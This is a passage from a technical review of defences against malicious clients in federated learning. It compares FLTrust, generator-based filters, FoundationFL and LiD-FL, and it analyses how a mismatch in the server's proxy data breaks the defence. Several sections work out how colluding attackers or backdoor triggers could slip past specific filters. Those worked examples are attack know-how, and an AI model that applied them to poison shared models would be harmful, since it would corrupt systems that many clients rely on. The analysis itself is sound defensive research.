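The tests used COMPAS, a set of criminal records for predicting reoffending, and Adult, a set for predicting income. The server held 1% of the training data and generated another 4%. In the harder setting, a fifth of the clients were malicious, some attacking fairness and others accuracy. GuardFed reached 65.8% accuracy on COMPAS with a fairness gap of 0.055, while FLTrust reached 63.2% with a gap of 0.217. On Adult, the coordinate-wise median did nearly as well as GuardFed with no server data. Its accuracy was 82.1% with a gap of 0.018, compared with GuardFed's 82.6%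 and 0.015. The paper calls its uneven split highly non-IID, but the split used α = 5, making it much milder than those in most tests of image defences, which use values of 0.1 to 1.

Generated records seem to help, since accuracy and fairness both improved as the server's dataset grew from the 1% of real records to 10%. With attackers present on Adult, going from 4% to 10% cut the fairness gap from about 0.07 to 0.01. However, the main results give a gap of 0.015 at 5% in the same setting, so nearly all of that drop would have to come between 4% and 5%, which suggests the measurements are noisy. The benefit may also come from the longer training that a larger dataset brings. A run with 5% real data, or with the 1% repeated, would have separated these explanations, but the paper includes neither.

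A small seed is most dangerous when the server measures the fairness gap. One percent of a dataset with thousands of records may be a few dozen people, and perhaps ten of them belong to the smaller group and have a positive label. The server then judges every client's fairness by a pattern it learned from about ten people, no matter how many synthetic records it generates.

### Training a generator on the global model

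Zafar and colleagues do without real records altogether. They put the global model in the place of a conditional GAN's discriminator and keep it fixed, so the generator only has to produce inputs that the global model assigns to the requested class:

$$\min_{G}\; \mathbb{E}_{z,y}\Big[\ell\big(w_t(G(z\mid y)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $z$ is random noise, $y$ is a randomly chosen class, $G(z\mid y)$ is the generated image, $w_t(\cdot)$ gives the global model's class probabilities, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives class $y$ a high probability. Each round, the server trains the generator while the clients train locally, then generates the same number of images for each class. Training the generator takes longest in the early rounds, when the global model changes most, and takes longer when the clients' data differ a lot.

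The images need not be recognizable. Zafar and colleagues say that they lie along the global model's decision boundaries, the surfaces where its answer changes from one class to another, and that poisoned updates shift these boundaries. But the loss doesn't obviously produce such images, because it is lowest when the model is most confident, which usually means far from a boundary. It also doesn't reward variety, so a generator could achieve a low loss by making a single convincing image per class. The support for the claim that the images lie along the boundaries is a drawing of a toy problem with two-dimensional data.

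The server then runs each client's model on the generated images and gives it a score $s_k$, either its accuracy or its loss with the sign reversed. Zafar and colleagues tried three filters. The table shows the results of applying them to five clients in two cases. In the first, three honest clients score 0.95, 0.92 and 0.91, and two attackers score 0.30 and 0.10. In the second, all five are honest and score 0.95, 0.92, 0.91, 0.88 and 0.85.

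| Filter | Accepts a client if | Kept with two attackers | Kept with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | $s_k$ exceeds a preset value (here 0.8) | 3 | 5 |
| Adaptive | $s_k$ exceeds the mean score | 3 | 3 |
| Clustered | $s_k$ falls in the same group as the best score, after sorting the scores into two groups | 3 | 3 |

The adaptive filter rejects clients that score below the mean, and the clustered filter splits clients into two groups and rejects one, so both reject at least one client in almost every round. But neither needs an honest majority. If six of ten clients are malicious and score 0.1 while the honest ones score 0.9, the mean is 0.42 and only the honest clients pass. SD-CSFL would fail in this case because it keeps the middle scores.

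### Results with similar and different clients

In the experiments, the server sampled 10 of 100 clients per round. Attackers sent random noise, reversed and enlarged their updates, trained on shifted labels, or sent a negative multiple of the average honest update. The table gives accuracy with no attack, then the lowest accuracy under any of the four attacks when 30% of clients were malicious.

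| Clients' split | Dataset | Plain average | Adaptive | Clustered | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 100 | MNIST | 99% → 10% | 99% → 99% | 99% → 99% | 99% → 99% |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 89% → 10% | 89% → 88% | 89% → 88% | 89% → 88% |
| | CIFAR-10 | 88% → 10% | 88% → 87% | 88% → 87% | 56% → 56% |
| α = 1 | Fashion-MNIST | 88% → 10% | 88% → 87% | 89% → 88% | 87% → 87% |
| | CIFAR-10 | 87% → 10% | 85% → 85% | 87% → 82% | 51% → 51% |
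| α = 0.1 | MNIST | 99% → 10% | 98% → 11% | 98% → 11% | 62% → 54% |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 85% → 10% | 10% → 10% | 10% → 10% | 33% → 29% |
| | CIFAR-10 | 69% → 10% | 71% → 41% | 73% → 24% | 29% → 24% |

With nearly identical clients, the adaptive filter kept CIFAR-10 accuracy at 87% or 88% under every attack, while the median, the geometric median and MultiKrum each fell to 30% or less under at least one attack. Random sampling probably explains part of the difference. When 30 of 100 clients are malicious, a random sample of 10 has a malicious majority in about 4% of rounds, or about eight in 200. Rules that depend on an honest majority can fail badly in those rounds.

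It is hard to choose a threshold in advance, as the fixed filter and PDGAN both do. The fixed filter worked on MNIST but rejected 97% of honest updates on CIFAR-10. The adaptive filter also rejected honest updates on CIFAR-10, but fewer. It accepted 96% of them when 30% of clients were malicious but only 60% when none were. Attackers' low scores reduce the mean enough for nearly every honest client to pass. Without attackers, honest clients are compared only with one another, so more of them fail.

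At α = 0.1 the defence failed on Fashion-MNIST. With no attack, the adaptive filter reached only 10% accuracy, the same as guessing, while plain averaging reached 85%. The adaptive filter also stayed at 10% in 11 of the 12 attack settings. The clustered filter fell to 10% with no attack too, although it reached 83% in two of the attack settings. These results contradict Zafar and colleagues' claim that their methods remain competitive without attackers on all three datasets.

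The adaptive filter caught at least 95% of malicious updates on Fashion-MNIST, so they do not explain the failure. But with no attack, it accepted only 36% of honest updates. A client that holds only shoes and bags will return a model that has partly forgotten shirts and so does badly on generated ones. If the server keeps rejecting such clients, the global model may end up recognising only the few classes that the accepted clients hold, and the generator then can't learn from it to produce useful images of the others. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning for Diffusion Models*, raised a similar doubt about generators that learn from the global model, because their quality depends on the model's, which suffers when clients differ greatly.

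This explanation is incomplete. CIFAR-10 is a harder task, yet the adaptive filter reached 71% accuracy there with no attack, and with 30% malicious clients it beat every rival Zafar and colleagues tested under all four attacks. On MNIST it withstood three of the attacks but fell to 11% under label shifting, while the geometric median kept 98%. A server could not have predicted the filter's failure on one dataset from its success on another.

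### Judging updates by a model the clients trained

Once the generator has done its job, the global model assigns every generated image to the class requested. A client's accuracy on these images is therefore the share on which its model agrees with the current global model:

$$s_k \approx \Pr_x\big[\hat y_k(x) = \hat y_t(x)\big]$$

where $\hat y_k$ and $\hat y_t$ are the classes chosen by the client's model and by the global model. A client that returned the global model unchanged, having learned nothing, would get a perfect score.

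If the global model is sound, disagreement is a reasonable warning sign, and the crude attacks in these experiments caused a lot of it. But suppose enough malicious updates got through in earlier rounds to make the global model confuse cats with dogs. The generator then produces something like a dog when given the label "cat", because the global model now classifies dogs as cats. Honest clients, whose training on real photographs corrects the mistake, label the image a dog and lose points, while attackers who maintain the confusion score well. FLTrust's reference data stay the same when the global model is damaged, so the server can still recognise an update that repairs it.

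The first round has a similar problem even without an attack. The global model starts with random parameters, so the generated images reflect random decisions, most of which honest training should change. If the server first trained the model on its own clean data, as Perifanis and Pavlidis did, it would start from a sound model. But it would already have a proxy dataset, though it might not want to rely on that dataset throughout training.

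Zafar and colleagues did not test their method against backdoors, which they acknowledge could evade it. The circularity may make this problem worse once the global model contains a backdoor. The generator searches for any input that the model assigns to the requested class, and the trigger is designed to make the model assign inputs to the attacker's target class. If the generator finds the trigger, the test set will contain triggered images labelled with that class. Honest clients whose training weakens the backdoor would then score lower.

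An adaptive attacker can also train a similar generator, because the server trains its own using only the global model, which it sends to every sampled client. The attacker can then adjust its update until it passes. This is an unusual advantage, since with FLTrust the attacker at least has to guess the server's examples. Zafar and colleagues assume that attackers know the defence, but they leave tests against adaptive attackers to future work.

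Attackers could also cooperate if the server scores clients by loss, which has no upper limit. Suppose eight honest clients each have a loss of 0.3, one attacker has a loss of 5, and another sends a model with a loss of 1,000. The mean is about 101, so the attacker with a loss of 5 passes the adaptive filter. It also passes the clustered filter, because the loss of 1,000 forms a group by itself. Scoring by accuracy limits this trick, because no client can score below zero.

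### Collecting generators from the clients

Clients could supply the knowledge that the global model lacks. In Peng and colleagues' method, FedDDPM, every client trains a diffusion model on its own data before federated training starts and uploads the model to the server. The server generates images from each model, in proportion to the size of the client's dataset, and pools them. After each round of averaging, the server trains the shared diffusion model further on the pooled images. The method was designed to improve this shared model rather than to defend against attackers.

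The pooled images resemble the clients' data fairly closely, even when each client holds an unusual mix. Peng and colleagues measured this by FID, a distance between two sets of images that is lower when they are more alike. For CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and α = 0.1, the pooled images had an FID of 17.4. The shared model's images scored 21.7, compared with 35.3 under plain averaging. A model trained only on the pooled images scored 47.3, so the pooled images could not replace the clients' data. They might still serve as a proxy dataset, since FLTrust's 100 examples were also too few to train a good model.

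To use them that way for a classifier, the server would need labels, which FedDDPM's diffusion models don't provide. Clients could instead send models that generate images by class, or the server could use a score that ignores labels, such as SD-CSFL's entropy. Sharing the models also poses a privacy risk, because a diffusion model trained for many passes on few images may reproduce some of them. With 100 clients, each trains for 400 passes on an average of about 500 CIFAR-10 images. FedDDPM deals with this risk by assuming that clients can trust the server.

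The server, in turn, has to trust the clients. A malicious client can upload a generator that produces mislabelled images, or images with a trigger, and the server will add them to the dataset it treats as clean. The client can also exaggerate the size of its own dataset. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and every client reports 500 images, the attackers supply 20% of the pooled data, but their share rises to 71% if they report 5,000 each. The server builds the dataset once, before training, so this contamination would affect every round. The convergence analysis assumes that the pooled images follow the clients' overall distribution, and a generator from one malicious client would violate that assumption.

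The early collection has an advantage over a generator trained on the global model because an attacker who takes over a client halfway through training is too late to alter the proxy dataset.

### Collecting class statistics

Clients can send much less than a whole generator. In FedKT-CSD, the method Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026) present in *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning*, each client uses a public autoencoder, in which one network compresses an image into a short list of numbers and another turns the list back into an image. The method generates a dataset in a single exchange so that the server can train a model on it.

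Each client compresses its images into vectors $v$ of 128 numbers and shortens any vector longer than a limit $R$. For each class $c$ it adds up the vectors, adds up their outer products $vv^\top$, and counts the images. Secure aggregation then gives the server only the totals over all clients, $S_c$, $Q_c$ and $n_c$. The server adds random noise to $S_c$ and $Q_c$ and calculates a mean and a covariance for the class:

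$$\mu_c = \frac{S_c}{n_c}, \qquad \Sigma_c = \frac{Q_c}{n_c} - \mu_c\mu_c^\top$$

After small corrections for the noise, it draws new vectors from a normal distribution with this mean and covariance and decodes them into images. The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the output.

The totals are the same however the images are divided among the clients, so non-IID clients cause no difficulty. Hoefler and colleagues trained classifiers on the generated images alone and tested them on real ones. On satellite photographs, accuracy was 81.0% at α = 0.1 and 80.5% when each client held only two classes. The best competing method, which had no such privacy guarantee, fell from 75.8% to 54.6%. Increasing the number of clients to 1,000 made no real difference. On microscope images of blood cells in eight classes, accuracy was about 75%, even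 though the autoencoder had been trained on ordinary photographs.

This approach is well suited to producing proxy data. The server learns the clients' overall class counts, so it can match their proportions, and the images' appearance comes from the clients' own data. But the images are coarse, because one normal distribution describes each class. They preserve the differences among 100 similar classes less well, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only about 29%. Stronger privacy also lowers accuracy. On ten classes of everyday photographs, it fell from about 62% to 25% when Hoefler and colleagues tightened the privacy limit tenfold.

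The method is, however, as vulnerable to a malicious client as plain averaging. Suppose each vector is a single number, the limit $R$ is 3, and honest clients hold 90 trucks with an average of 2, for a total of 180. A malicious client that claims 10 trucks can send a total of −280, which moves the class mean from 2 to −1. Within the limit, the lowest total it could send is −30, which would move the mean to 1.5. But clients apply the limit themselves, and secure aggregation prevents the server from checking. A server that could enforce the limit would still need to verify the counts, since a client that claimed 1,000 trucks could send −3,000 and move the mean to about −2.6.

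The attacker could use this to make generated "trucks" look like cars, and a server that judged updates on those images would penalise honest clients. Differential privacy does not prevent this, because it limits the effect of one record only if the client follows the protocol. Hoefler and colleagues acknowledge that noisy labels would degrade the statistics, but do not consider deliberate poisoning.

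A server that gave up secure aggregation at this stage could see each client's class statistics and take their median instead of their sum. This might work better than taking the median of model updates, because two clients with very different mixes of cats and trucks will send very different updates, but their averages for the truck class may be very similar. The median would still need an honest majority among the clients that hold each class, and only two or three clients might hold a rare class.

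## The case for defences that need no server data

Since every source of proxy data has drawbacks, some researchers conclude that a defence should not depend on server data. Such a defence has no independent reference and must rely on another assumption, usually that most clients are honest.

### Objections to server data

Proxy data should resemble the clients' data, but Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) point out in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* that this resemblance can raise privacy concerns. Resemblance alone reveals nothing about a client, so the risk depends on how the data are collected. Paid staff can write out digits without anyone losing privacy, but a hospital network that needs matching scans has to get them from patients, and the hospitals chose federated learning to avoid gathering patients' scans on a central server.

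Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) add in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* that a server can hardly know how the clients' data are distributed. An unrepresentative sample can be worse than none, as when the angle filter of Mai and colleagues rejected every honest update and stopped training.

However, the privacy argument for defences without server data is limited, because most of them also need to see each client's update and so cannot run under secure aggregation.

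### FoundationFL: copying one client's update

Minghong Fang, who also co-wrote the FLTrust paper, and colleagues argue that the median and the trimmed mean are good enough if the server first makes the set of updates more uniform. In their method, FoundationFL, the server does this by adding synthetic updates, so it needs no images, labels or generator.

The server first finds the largest and smallest value that any client sent for each parameter. These values form two vectors, $\Delta_{\max}$ and $\Delta_{\min}$. It scores each client by the distance from its update to the nearer of the two:

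$$s_k = \min\big(\|\Delta_k-\Delta_{\max}\|,\ \|\Delta_k-\Delta_{\min}\|\big)$$

The server picks the client with the highest score and copies its update, usually half as many times as there are clients. It then takes the coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean of the originals and copies together. With 100 clients, the chosen update accounts for 51 of the 150 updates.

Fang and colleagues tested this on six datasets with 20% malicious clients. The table gives the highest test error under six untargeted attacks.

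| Dataset | Plain average, no attack | Trimmed mean | FoundationFL, trimmed mean | Median | FoundationFL, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5% | 27% | 5% | 23% | 7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 18% | 47% | 20% | 35% | 21% |
| Phone sensors | 5% | 26% | 9% | 17% | 9% |
| Shopping records | 17% | 47% | 22% | 49% | 24% |
| Celebrity faces | 23% | 56% | 25% | 47% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 22% | 79% | 25% | 84% | 25% |

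On CIFAR-10 the copies also cut the success rate of a backdoor attack with enlarged updates from 96% to 2%. But when the server drew random updates with the same mean and spread as the clients' instead of using copies, the trimmed mean's error on MNIST under the Trim attack rose to 91%.

Fang and colleagues did not compare FoundationFL with FLTrust or any other defence that uses server data. Their results can be roughly compared with FLTrust's because both sets of experiments used the Trim attack with 20% malicious clients. The next table shows, in percentage points, each defence's error under that attack minus the error of plain averaging without an attack in the same paper.

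| Dataset | FLTrust | FoundationFL, trimmed mean | FoundationFL, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, uneven split | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Phone sensors | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The models and training differed, so these small gaps mean little, but FoundationFL seems about as good as FLTrust when a fifth of the clients are malicious. FLTrust holds up better against more attackers. On MNIST, FoundationFL's error was at most 12% with 45% malicious clients. At 50%, under an attack designed for Krum, its error rose to 64% with the trimmed mean and 27% with the median. FLTrust withstood existing attacks on MNIST until 90% of clients were malicious.

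The theory behind FoundationFL is weaker than its results, because the convergence proof doesn't cover the method that Fang and colleagues tested. The proof assumes that the server computes the synthetic updates from a clean dataset with the same distribution as the clients' data. Fang and colleagues criticise this assumption in other defences, though they make it only for the analysis.

The paper attributes the method's success to lower variance among the updates. That variance fell from 3.39 to 0.41 under the Trim attack when copies were added to the median. But adding 50 copies to a given set of 100 updates can reduce the variance by at most a third, so most of the drop must have another cause. Perhaps training went better and honest updates became more alike.

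Two attackers working together can also exploit the score. Suppose eight honest clients send values near 1 for a parameter and two attackers send 50 and 100. The honest clients are close to the minimum and score almost zero, the attacker at 100 scores zero, and the attacker at 50 scores about 49. The server therefore makes five copies of the 50. A trimmed mean that drops the two highest and two lowest values is left with six honest values and five 50s, which average about 23. Without the copies, it would have dropped both attackers' values. The median resists this attack, but it fails if three of ten clients are attackers and send 50, 50 and 100. The attack works just as well on a model with many parameters if the attackers send these values for every parameter. Fang and colleagues tested two adaptive attacks, but neither targets the score.

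### LiD-FL: keeping several models

Liu, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *LiD-FL*, apply the short-list approach of Charikar and colleagues to federated learning with a dishonest majority. The server keeps a list of $q$ global models, where

$$q \ge \lfloor 1/h \rfloor$$

and $h$ is the share of clients that are honest. In each round:

1. The server picks one model from the list and one client, both at random, and the client trains the model.
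2. The server adds the result to the list, which now has $q+1$ models, and sends the whole list to every client.
3. Each client tests the models on validation data of its own and votes for the one with the lowest loss.
4. The server drops the model with the fewest votes.

If 40% of clients are honest, the clients vote on three models and the server keeps the two with the most votes. Suppose the honest clients all vote for the same model. To eliminate it, the attackers would have to give each of the other two models more than 40% of the votes, but they have only 60% in total.

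The server returns the list instead of choosing a final model, and each client uses whichever model does best on its own data. This suits a phone keyboard, where each phone can run its own choice. It is less useful to a company that wants one model for new customers, since malicious clients could lie about which model is best. The company could choose for itself with a few clean examples, but the defence would then need server data.

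Liu, Shan and colleagues tested LiD-FL with 35 clients on 62 classes of handwritten characters. With 60% of clients malicious, a small neural network trained with it reached 71% to 73% accuracy under six attacks. The median, the geometric median and plain averaging each fell to 1% under at least one attack. On CIFAR-10, LiD-FL reached 50% to 53%. The competing methods did better under random noise, at 57% to 63%, but none exceeded 25% under the other attacks.

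The neural network's reported results with 80% malicious clients are identical to those with 60%, including the standard deviations, under four of the six attacks, which suggests a copying error. The results for a simpler model look more reliable. Its lowest accuracy under any attack was 57% with 40% malicious clients, 55% with 60% and 49% with 80%.

These figures are for the model in the list with the highest average accuracy across all clients' test data. The experiments did not include FLTrust, and all clients' data came from the same distribution, which the convergence proof also assumes. Non-IID data could be a serious problem, because honest clients might vote for different models, each choosing the one that suits its own data. Liu, Shan and colleagues leave this case to future work.

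Training is also slow, because a round is sure to help only if the server picks both the best model and an honest client. The probability of this is at least $h/q$, which is 20% when 40% of clients are honest and 4% when 20% are. When 20% are honest, every client also has to download and test six models per round.

### When honest updates cluster in the wrong place

Defences that compare clients' updates tend to trust those that lie close together. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning*, found that this is unsafe even without an attacker. They divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 100 honest clients and plotted the updates from six rounds of training. In each round, many updates formed a dense group some distance from the average of the honest updates, a pattern they call gradient skew.

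Their attack, STRIKE, hides malicious updates in that group. The attacker, who can see the honest updates, computes their mean and their coordinate-wise median. The median tends to lie nearer the dense group, so the attacker looks for the group by moving from the mean towards the median:

$$u = \Delta_{\text{median}} - \Delta_{\text{mean}}$$

When $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious, the attacker selects the $n-2f$ honest updates that lie furthest in this direction. It then places its own updates as far from the honest average as it can while keeping them no further from any selected update than the selected updates are from each other.

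With 100 clients, 20 of them attackers, this gives a cluster of 60 honest and 20 malicious updates, with 20 honest updates outside it. A defence that expects 20 attackers will tend to keep the cluster and discard the other 20 updates, which may come from the clients whose data the model most needs. On handwritten characters, the STRIKE attack improved on the best earlier attack by 57.84% against DnC, a defence that removes outliers along the direction in which updates vary most.

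An honest majority therefore gives less protection than it seems to when clients' data differ. FoundationFL may be especially vulnerable because it gives one client's update a third of the weight. It did well on MNIST when each client had only four of the ten digits, with errors of at most 11%, but Fang and colleagues did not test it against STRIKE. FLTrust doesn't look for clusters, so a malicious update gains nothing merely by being in one.

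### Guessing the number of attackers

Many defences, including the trimmed mean, also need an estimate of how many clients are malicious. Chen and colleagues studied what happens when the estimate $\hat f$ differs from the true number $f$. If it is too low, training can diverge. If it is too high, the defence still works, but the worst-case error of even the best rule is proportional to

$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}$$

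With a correct estimate of the number of attackers, the bound of Bareilles and colleagues is 1/3 for 100 clients with 20 attackers. An estimate of 40 attackers gives 1, three times as large. Since the error also scales with how much honest clients differ, overestimating the number of attackers increases the error most when the clients are non-IID.

Chen and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, using the trimmed mean against attackers who sent random noise. The table shows accuracy.

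| Attackers assumed | No attackers, α = 0.1 | No attackers, α = 10 | Four attackers, α = 0.1 | Four attackers, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

Missing a single attacker was disastrous, even though the attack was crude. When clients had similar data, a server could assume the maximum of seven attackers and lose only about two points. When their data was very uneven, a server making the same assumption lost 22 points if there were no attackers and 11 if there were four.

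FoundationFL worked well on MNIST even when the server overestimated the number of attackers. Error stayed at 7% or below when the server trimmed for 30 attackers but only 10 or 20 were present. The median needs no estimate of this number. In LiD-FL, the server must know a minimum share of honest clients to set the length of the list.

### What takes the place of clean data

| Defence | Honest majority | Estimate of attackers | Clients' data | Extra work for clients | Clean server data |
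|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoundationFL, trimmed mean | Needed | Needed | Moderate differences tested | None | None |
| FoundationFL, median | Needed | Not needed | Moderate differences tested | None | None |
| LiD-FL | Not needed | Minimum honest share | Same distribution | Testing and voting every round | None |
| FLTrust | Not needed | Not needed | Must resemble the server's | None | About 100 examples |

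Defenders of server data reply that a small clean dataset can remove the need for most clients to be honest, and Liu, Shan and colleagues accept that FLTrust achieves this where such data exist. But in the sketch experiment by Perifanis and Pavlidis, with half the clients malicious, the backdoor's success rate under FLTrust was still rising when training stopped, from 3.0% at round 40 to 4.0% at round 50. They conclude that FLTrust slows the backdoor substantially but does not eliminate it.

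Direct comparisons give mixed results. In one test with 100 clients in *XFED* (2026), FLTrust lost at most 8.8 points of accuracy under seven attacks, while MultiKrum lost up to 17.5, the median 37.1 and the trimmed mean 43.4. But in a backdoor test on Fashion-MNIST in *Two Heads Are Better than One* (2025), FLAME, a defence that clusters updates and uses no server data, did better than FLTrust in 26 of 30 combinations of attack and data split. FLAME's worst result, however, was what appears to be a 42% attack success rate, compared with 29% for FLTrust's worst.

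The two sides also disagree about how likely a dishonest majority is. Fang and colleagues consider it impractical for an attacker to control half the clients in a large federation. Liu, Shan and colleagues point to Sybil attacks, in which one attacker registers many fake clients. They can both be right, because the risk depends on who can join. Hospitals that check each other's identity can reasonably expect most members to be honest, and may struggle to collect matching scans. An app that anyone can install is more exposed to fake clients, but its developer can often pay people to produce a hundred clean examples.

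## How much overlap with the clients' data is needed

A hundred clean examples are useful only if they resemble the clients' data closely enough. A proxy dataset can differ from the clients' pooled data in which classes it contains, their proportions, how the examples look and how many there are. A server can collect more examples or give extra weight to a rare class, but weighting can't add a missing class, such as frogs, or make sketches look like photographs.

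### How a mismatch changes the server's gradient

The effect of wrong proportions can be calculated. Let $p_c$ be class $c$'s share of the clients' pooled data, $q_c$ its share of the server's data, and $v_c$ the average gradient of the loss over examples of that class. Suppose for now that the examples of each class look alike in both places. The clients' gradient is then $\sum_c p_c v_c$ and the server's is $\sum_c q_c v_c$, so the server is off by

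$$\nabla f_0-\nabla F=\sum_c (q_c-p_c)\,v_c$$

Halving the distance introduced earlier, the sum of the absolute differences $|q_c-p_c|$, gives the total variation distance, $T$, which runs from 0 to 1. The overlap in class mix is $1-T$. Since no class gradient is longer than the longest one,

$$\|\nabla f_0-\nabla F\|\;\le\;\sum_c |q_c-p_c|\,\|v_c\|\;\le\;2T\,\max_c\|v_c\|$$

If the clients hold ten classes equally and 40% of the server's examples come from one class, that class is 30 percentage points above its share in the clients' data, and the other nine together are 30 points below theirs. $T$ is therefore 0.3, the overlap is 0.7, and the error is at most 0.6 times the longest class gradient.

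This bound is often too pessimistic. The differences $q_c-p_c$ add up to zero, so anything that all the class gradients have in common cancels out, which gives a second bound:

$$\|\nabla f_0-\nabla F\|\;\le\;T\,\max_{c,c'}\|v_c-v_{c'}\|$$

If images of cats and dogs produce similar gradients, a proxy dataset with too many cats and too few dogs should therefore do less harm than one with too many cats and too few trucks.

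If the server's examples of class $c$ look different from the clients', their average gradient is a different vector $\tilde v_c$, which adds $\sum_c q_c(\tilde v_c-v_c)$ to the server's error. A small dataset also adds random error. For $m$ examples drawn independently, the expected square of this error is $\sigma^2/m$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient between single examples. More examples reduce only the random error, so a large dataset that looks different from the clients' data can still give the wrong gradient.

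### Why the same mismatch does more harm late in training

As training approaches the best model for the clients' data, the clients' overall gradient shrinks to zero. The gradients for individual classes usually don't, but they cancel out when weighted by the clients' class proportions. If the server's data has different class proportions, they cancel only partly.

Suppose the clients hold equal numbers of cats and dogs, the server's data are 30% cats and 70% dogs, and the model has a single parameter. Early in training, the gradient is 5 on cats and 3 on dogs, so the clients' gradient is 4 and the server's is 3.6, an error of only 10%. Later, the gradient is 1.1 on cats and −0.9 on dogs. The clients' gradient is now 0.1, but the server's is 0.3 × 1.1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = −0.3. The error is still 0.4, but it is now four times the clients' gradient and reverses the sign. FLTrust would then reject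 any client whose update followed the clients' gradient.

With more parameters, the server's gradient always points within 90 degrees of the clients' gradient if the error is shorter than the clients' gradient. If the error is half as long, the angle is at most 30 degrees. If the error is longer than the clients' gradient, the server's gradient could point in any direction.

Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, build this into a convergence proof. Their defence, Grad-BANT, weights clients by how well their gradients line up with the server's, much as FLTrust does, and compresses the gradients to save communication. They assume that the server's error satisfies

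$$\|\nabla f_0-\nabla F\|^2\le \eta_0+\eta_1\|\nabla F\|^2$$

where $F$ is the honest clients' average loss and $\eta_1$ is below 1. The $\eta_1$ part shrinks along with the gradient and the $\eta_0$ part is fixed. Without compression, the average squared gradient over $R$ rounds is then at most

$$\frac{A}{R}+B\gamma+\frac{2\eta_0}{1-\eta_1}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the step size. $A$ depends on the starting point, the step size and the share of honest clients, and $B$ depends on how much the honest clients differ. More rounds reduce the first term and smaller steps reduce the second, but neither changes the third. If the fixed error comes from a label-mix mismatch, $\eta_0$ is at most proportional to $T^2$, so halving the mismatch cuts this part of the bound to a quarter.

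The class proportions stop mattering, however, if the model fits every class almost perfectly, because the gradients for all classes then shrink to nearly zero. Easy tasks may therefore tolerate a worse proxy dataset than hard ones.

### What a wrong direction does to FLTrust

In the earlier FLTrust example, the server's update was (1, 0), two honest clients sent (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8), and an attacker sent (−10, 0). The next table keeps the clients' updates the same and rotates the server's update.

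| Server's update | Angle turned | Weight of first honest client | Weight of second honest client | Weight of attacker | Global update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0° | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 | (0.71, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 90° | 1 | 0 | 0 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| (−0.28, 0.96) | 106° | 0.56 | 0 | 0.44 | (0.00, 0.33) |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | 127° | 0 | 0 | 1 | (−1, 0) |

At 90 degrees FLTrust still blocks the attacker, but it also gives zero weight to the second honest client, because that client's cosine has fallen from 0.6 to −0.8. The model keeps improving on the first client's data but learns nothing from the second's. At 106 degrees the attacker has almost as much weight as the remaining honest client and cancels that client's progress along the first coordinate. At 127 degrees both honest clients score zero, and FLTrust gives full weight to the attacker.

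A mismatch is therefore likely to exclude some honest clients first, which may reduce accuracy only slightly if others hold similar data. The collapse comes later, over a fairly narrow range of angles. An attacker who knew roughly how the server's data was skewed could succeed with a smaller error, by sending an update that fitted the skew.

### FLTrust with a skewed dataset

Cao and colleagues tested this by drawing a set share of the server's 100 examples from one class and the rest evenly from the others. A fifth of the clients were malicious. The table gives the highest test error across five attacks, one of which they designed against FLTrust. The overlap in the second row is for ten balanced classes. The phone sensor data have six classes and the tissue images eight, so their overlap is slightly higher.

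| Share from one class | Matching | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overlap in class mix** | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| MNIST, even split | 4% | 5% | 8% | 89% | 90% | 90% |
| MNIST, uneven split | 6% | 7% | 8% | 13% | 90% | 90% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 14% | 14% | 16% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 20% | 27% | 68% | 90% | 90% |
| Phone sensors | 5% | 5% | 6% | 9% | 48% | 48% |
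| Tissue images | 14% | 14% | 15% | 89% | 89% | 89% |

At an overlap of about 0.7, the error rose by up to seven points on CIFAR-10 and by no more than four on the other datasets. At about 0.5, four of the six models reached or came close to an error of 90%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

A server could not have found this out with a trial run on honest clients, because without an attack, the error on every dataset was at most four points higher at an overlap of 0.5 than with matching data. On Fashion-MNIST it was 15%, which looks acceptable, but two of the attacks raised it to 90%.

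Backdoors were less of a problem. The attack success rate never exceeded 6% at skews up to 80%. The low rate on CIFAR-10 at 80% skew is weak evidence, because the model had already collapsed. But on evenly split MNIST at the same skew, the attacked model had a test error of 6% and an attack success rate of 1%.

These results don't establish 0.7 as a general threshold. The defence failed on evenly split MNIST at 0.5 under an attack designed for Krum, but it withstood the same attack on unevenly split MNIST, which should be harder, with an error of 12%. The favoured class was always class 1, and the results might differ for another class.

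Increasing the skew in the test also reduced the number of examples from the other nine classes. In a dataset of 100 examples, those classes have four or five each at a 60% skew and about two each at 80%. Some of the damage may come from having so few examples of those classes, and a dataset of 1,000 examples with the same skew might do better.

If the server knows the clients' class mix, it can also correct the skew by giving more weight to examples from the rare classes. By the usual formula for effective sample size, a reweighted set of 100 examples with a 60% skew is worth about 49 balanced examples. Cao and colleagues did not try reweighting, but it might well have prevented the failures at 0.5, since 49 is near the size of the smallest dataset in their size test.

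Since the server's examples always came from the clients' own benchmarks, the table says nothing about a domain gap.

### When a class is missing altogether

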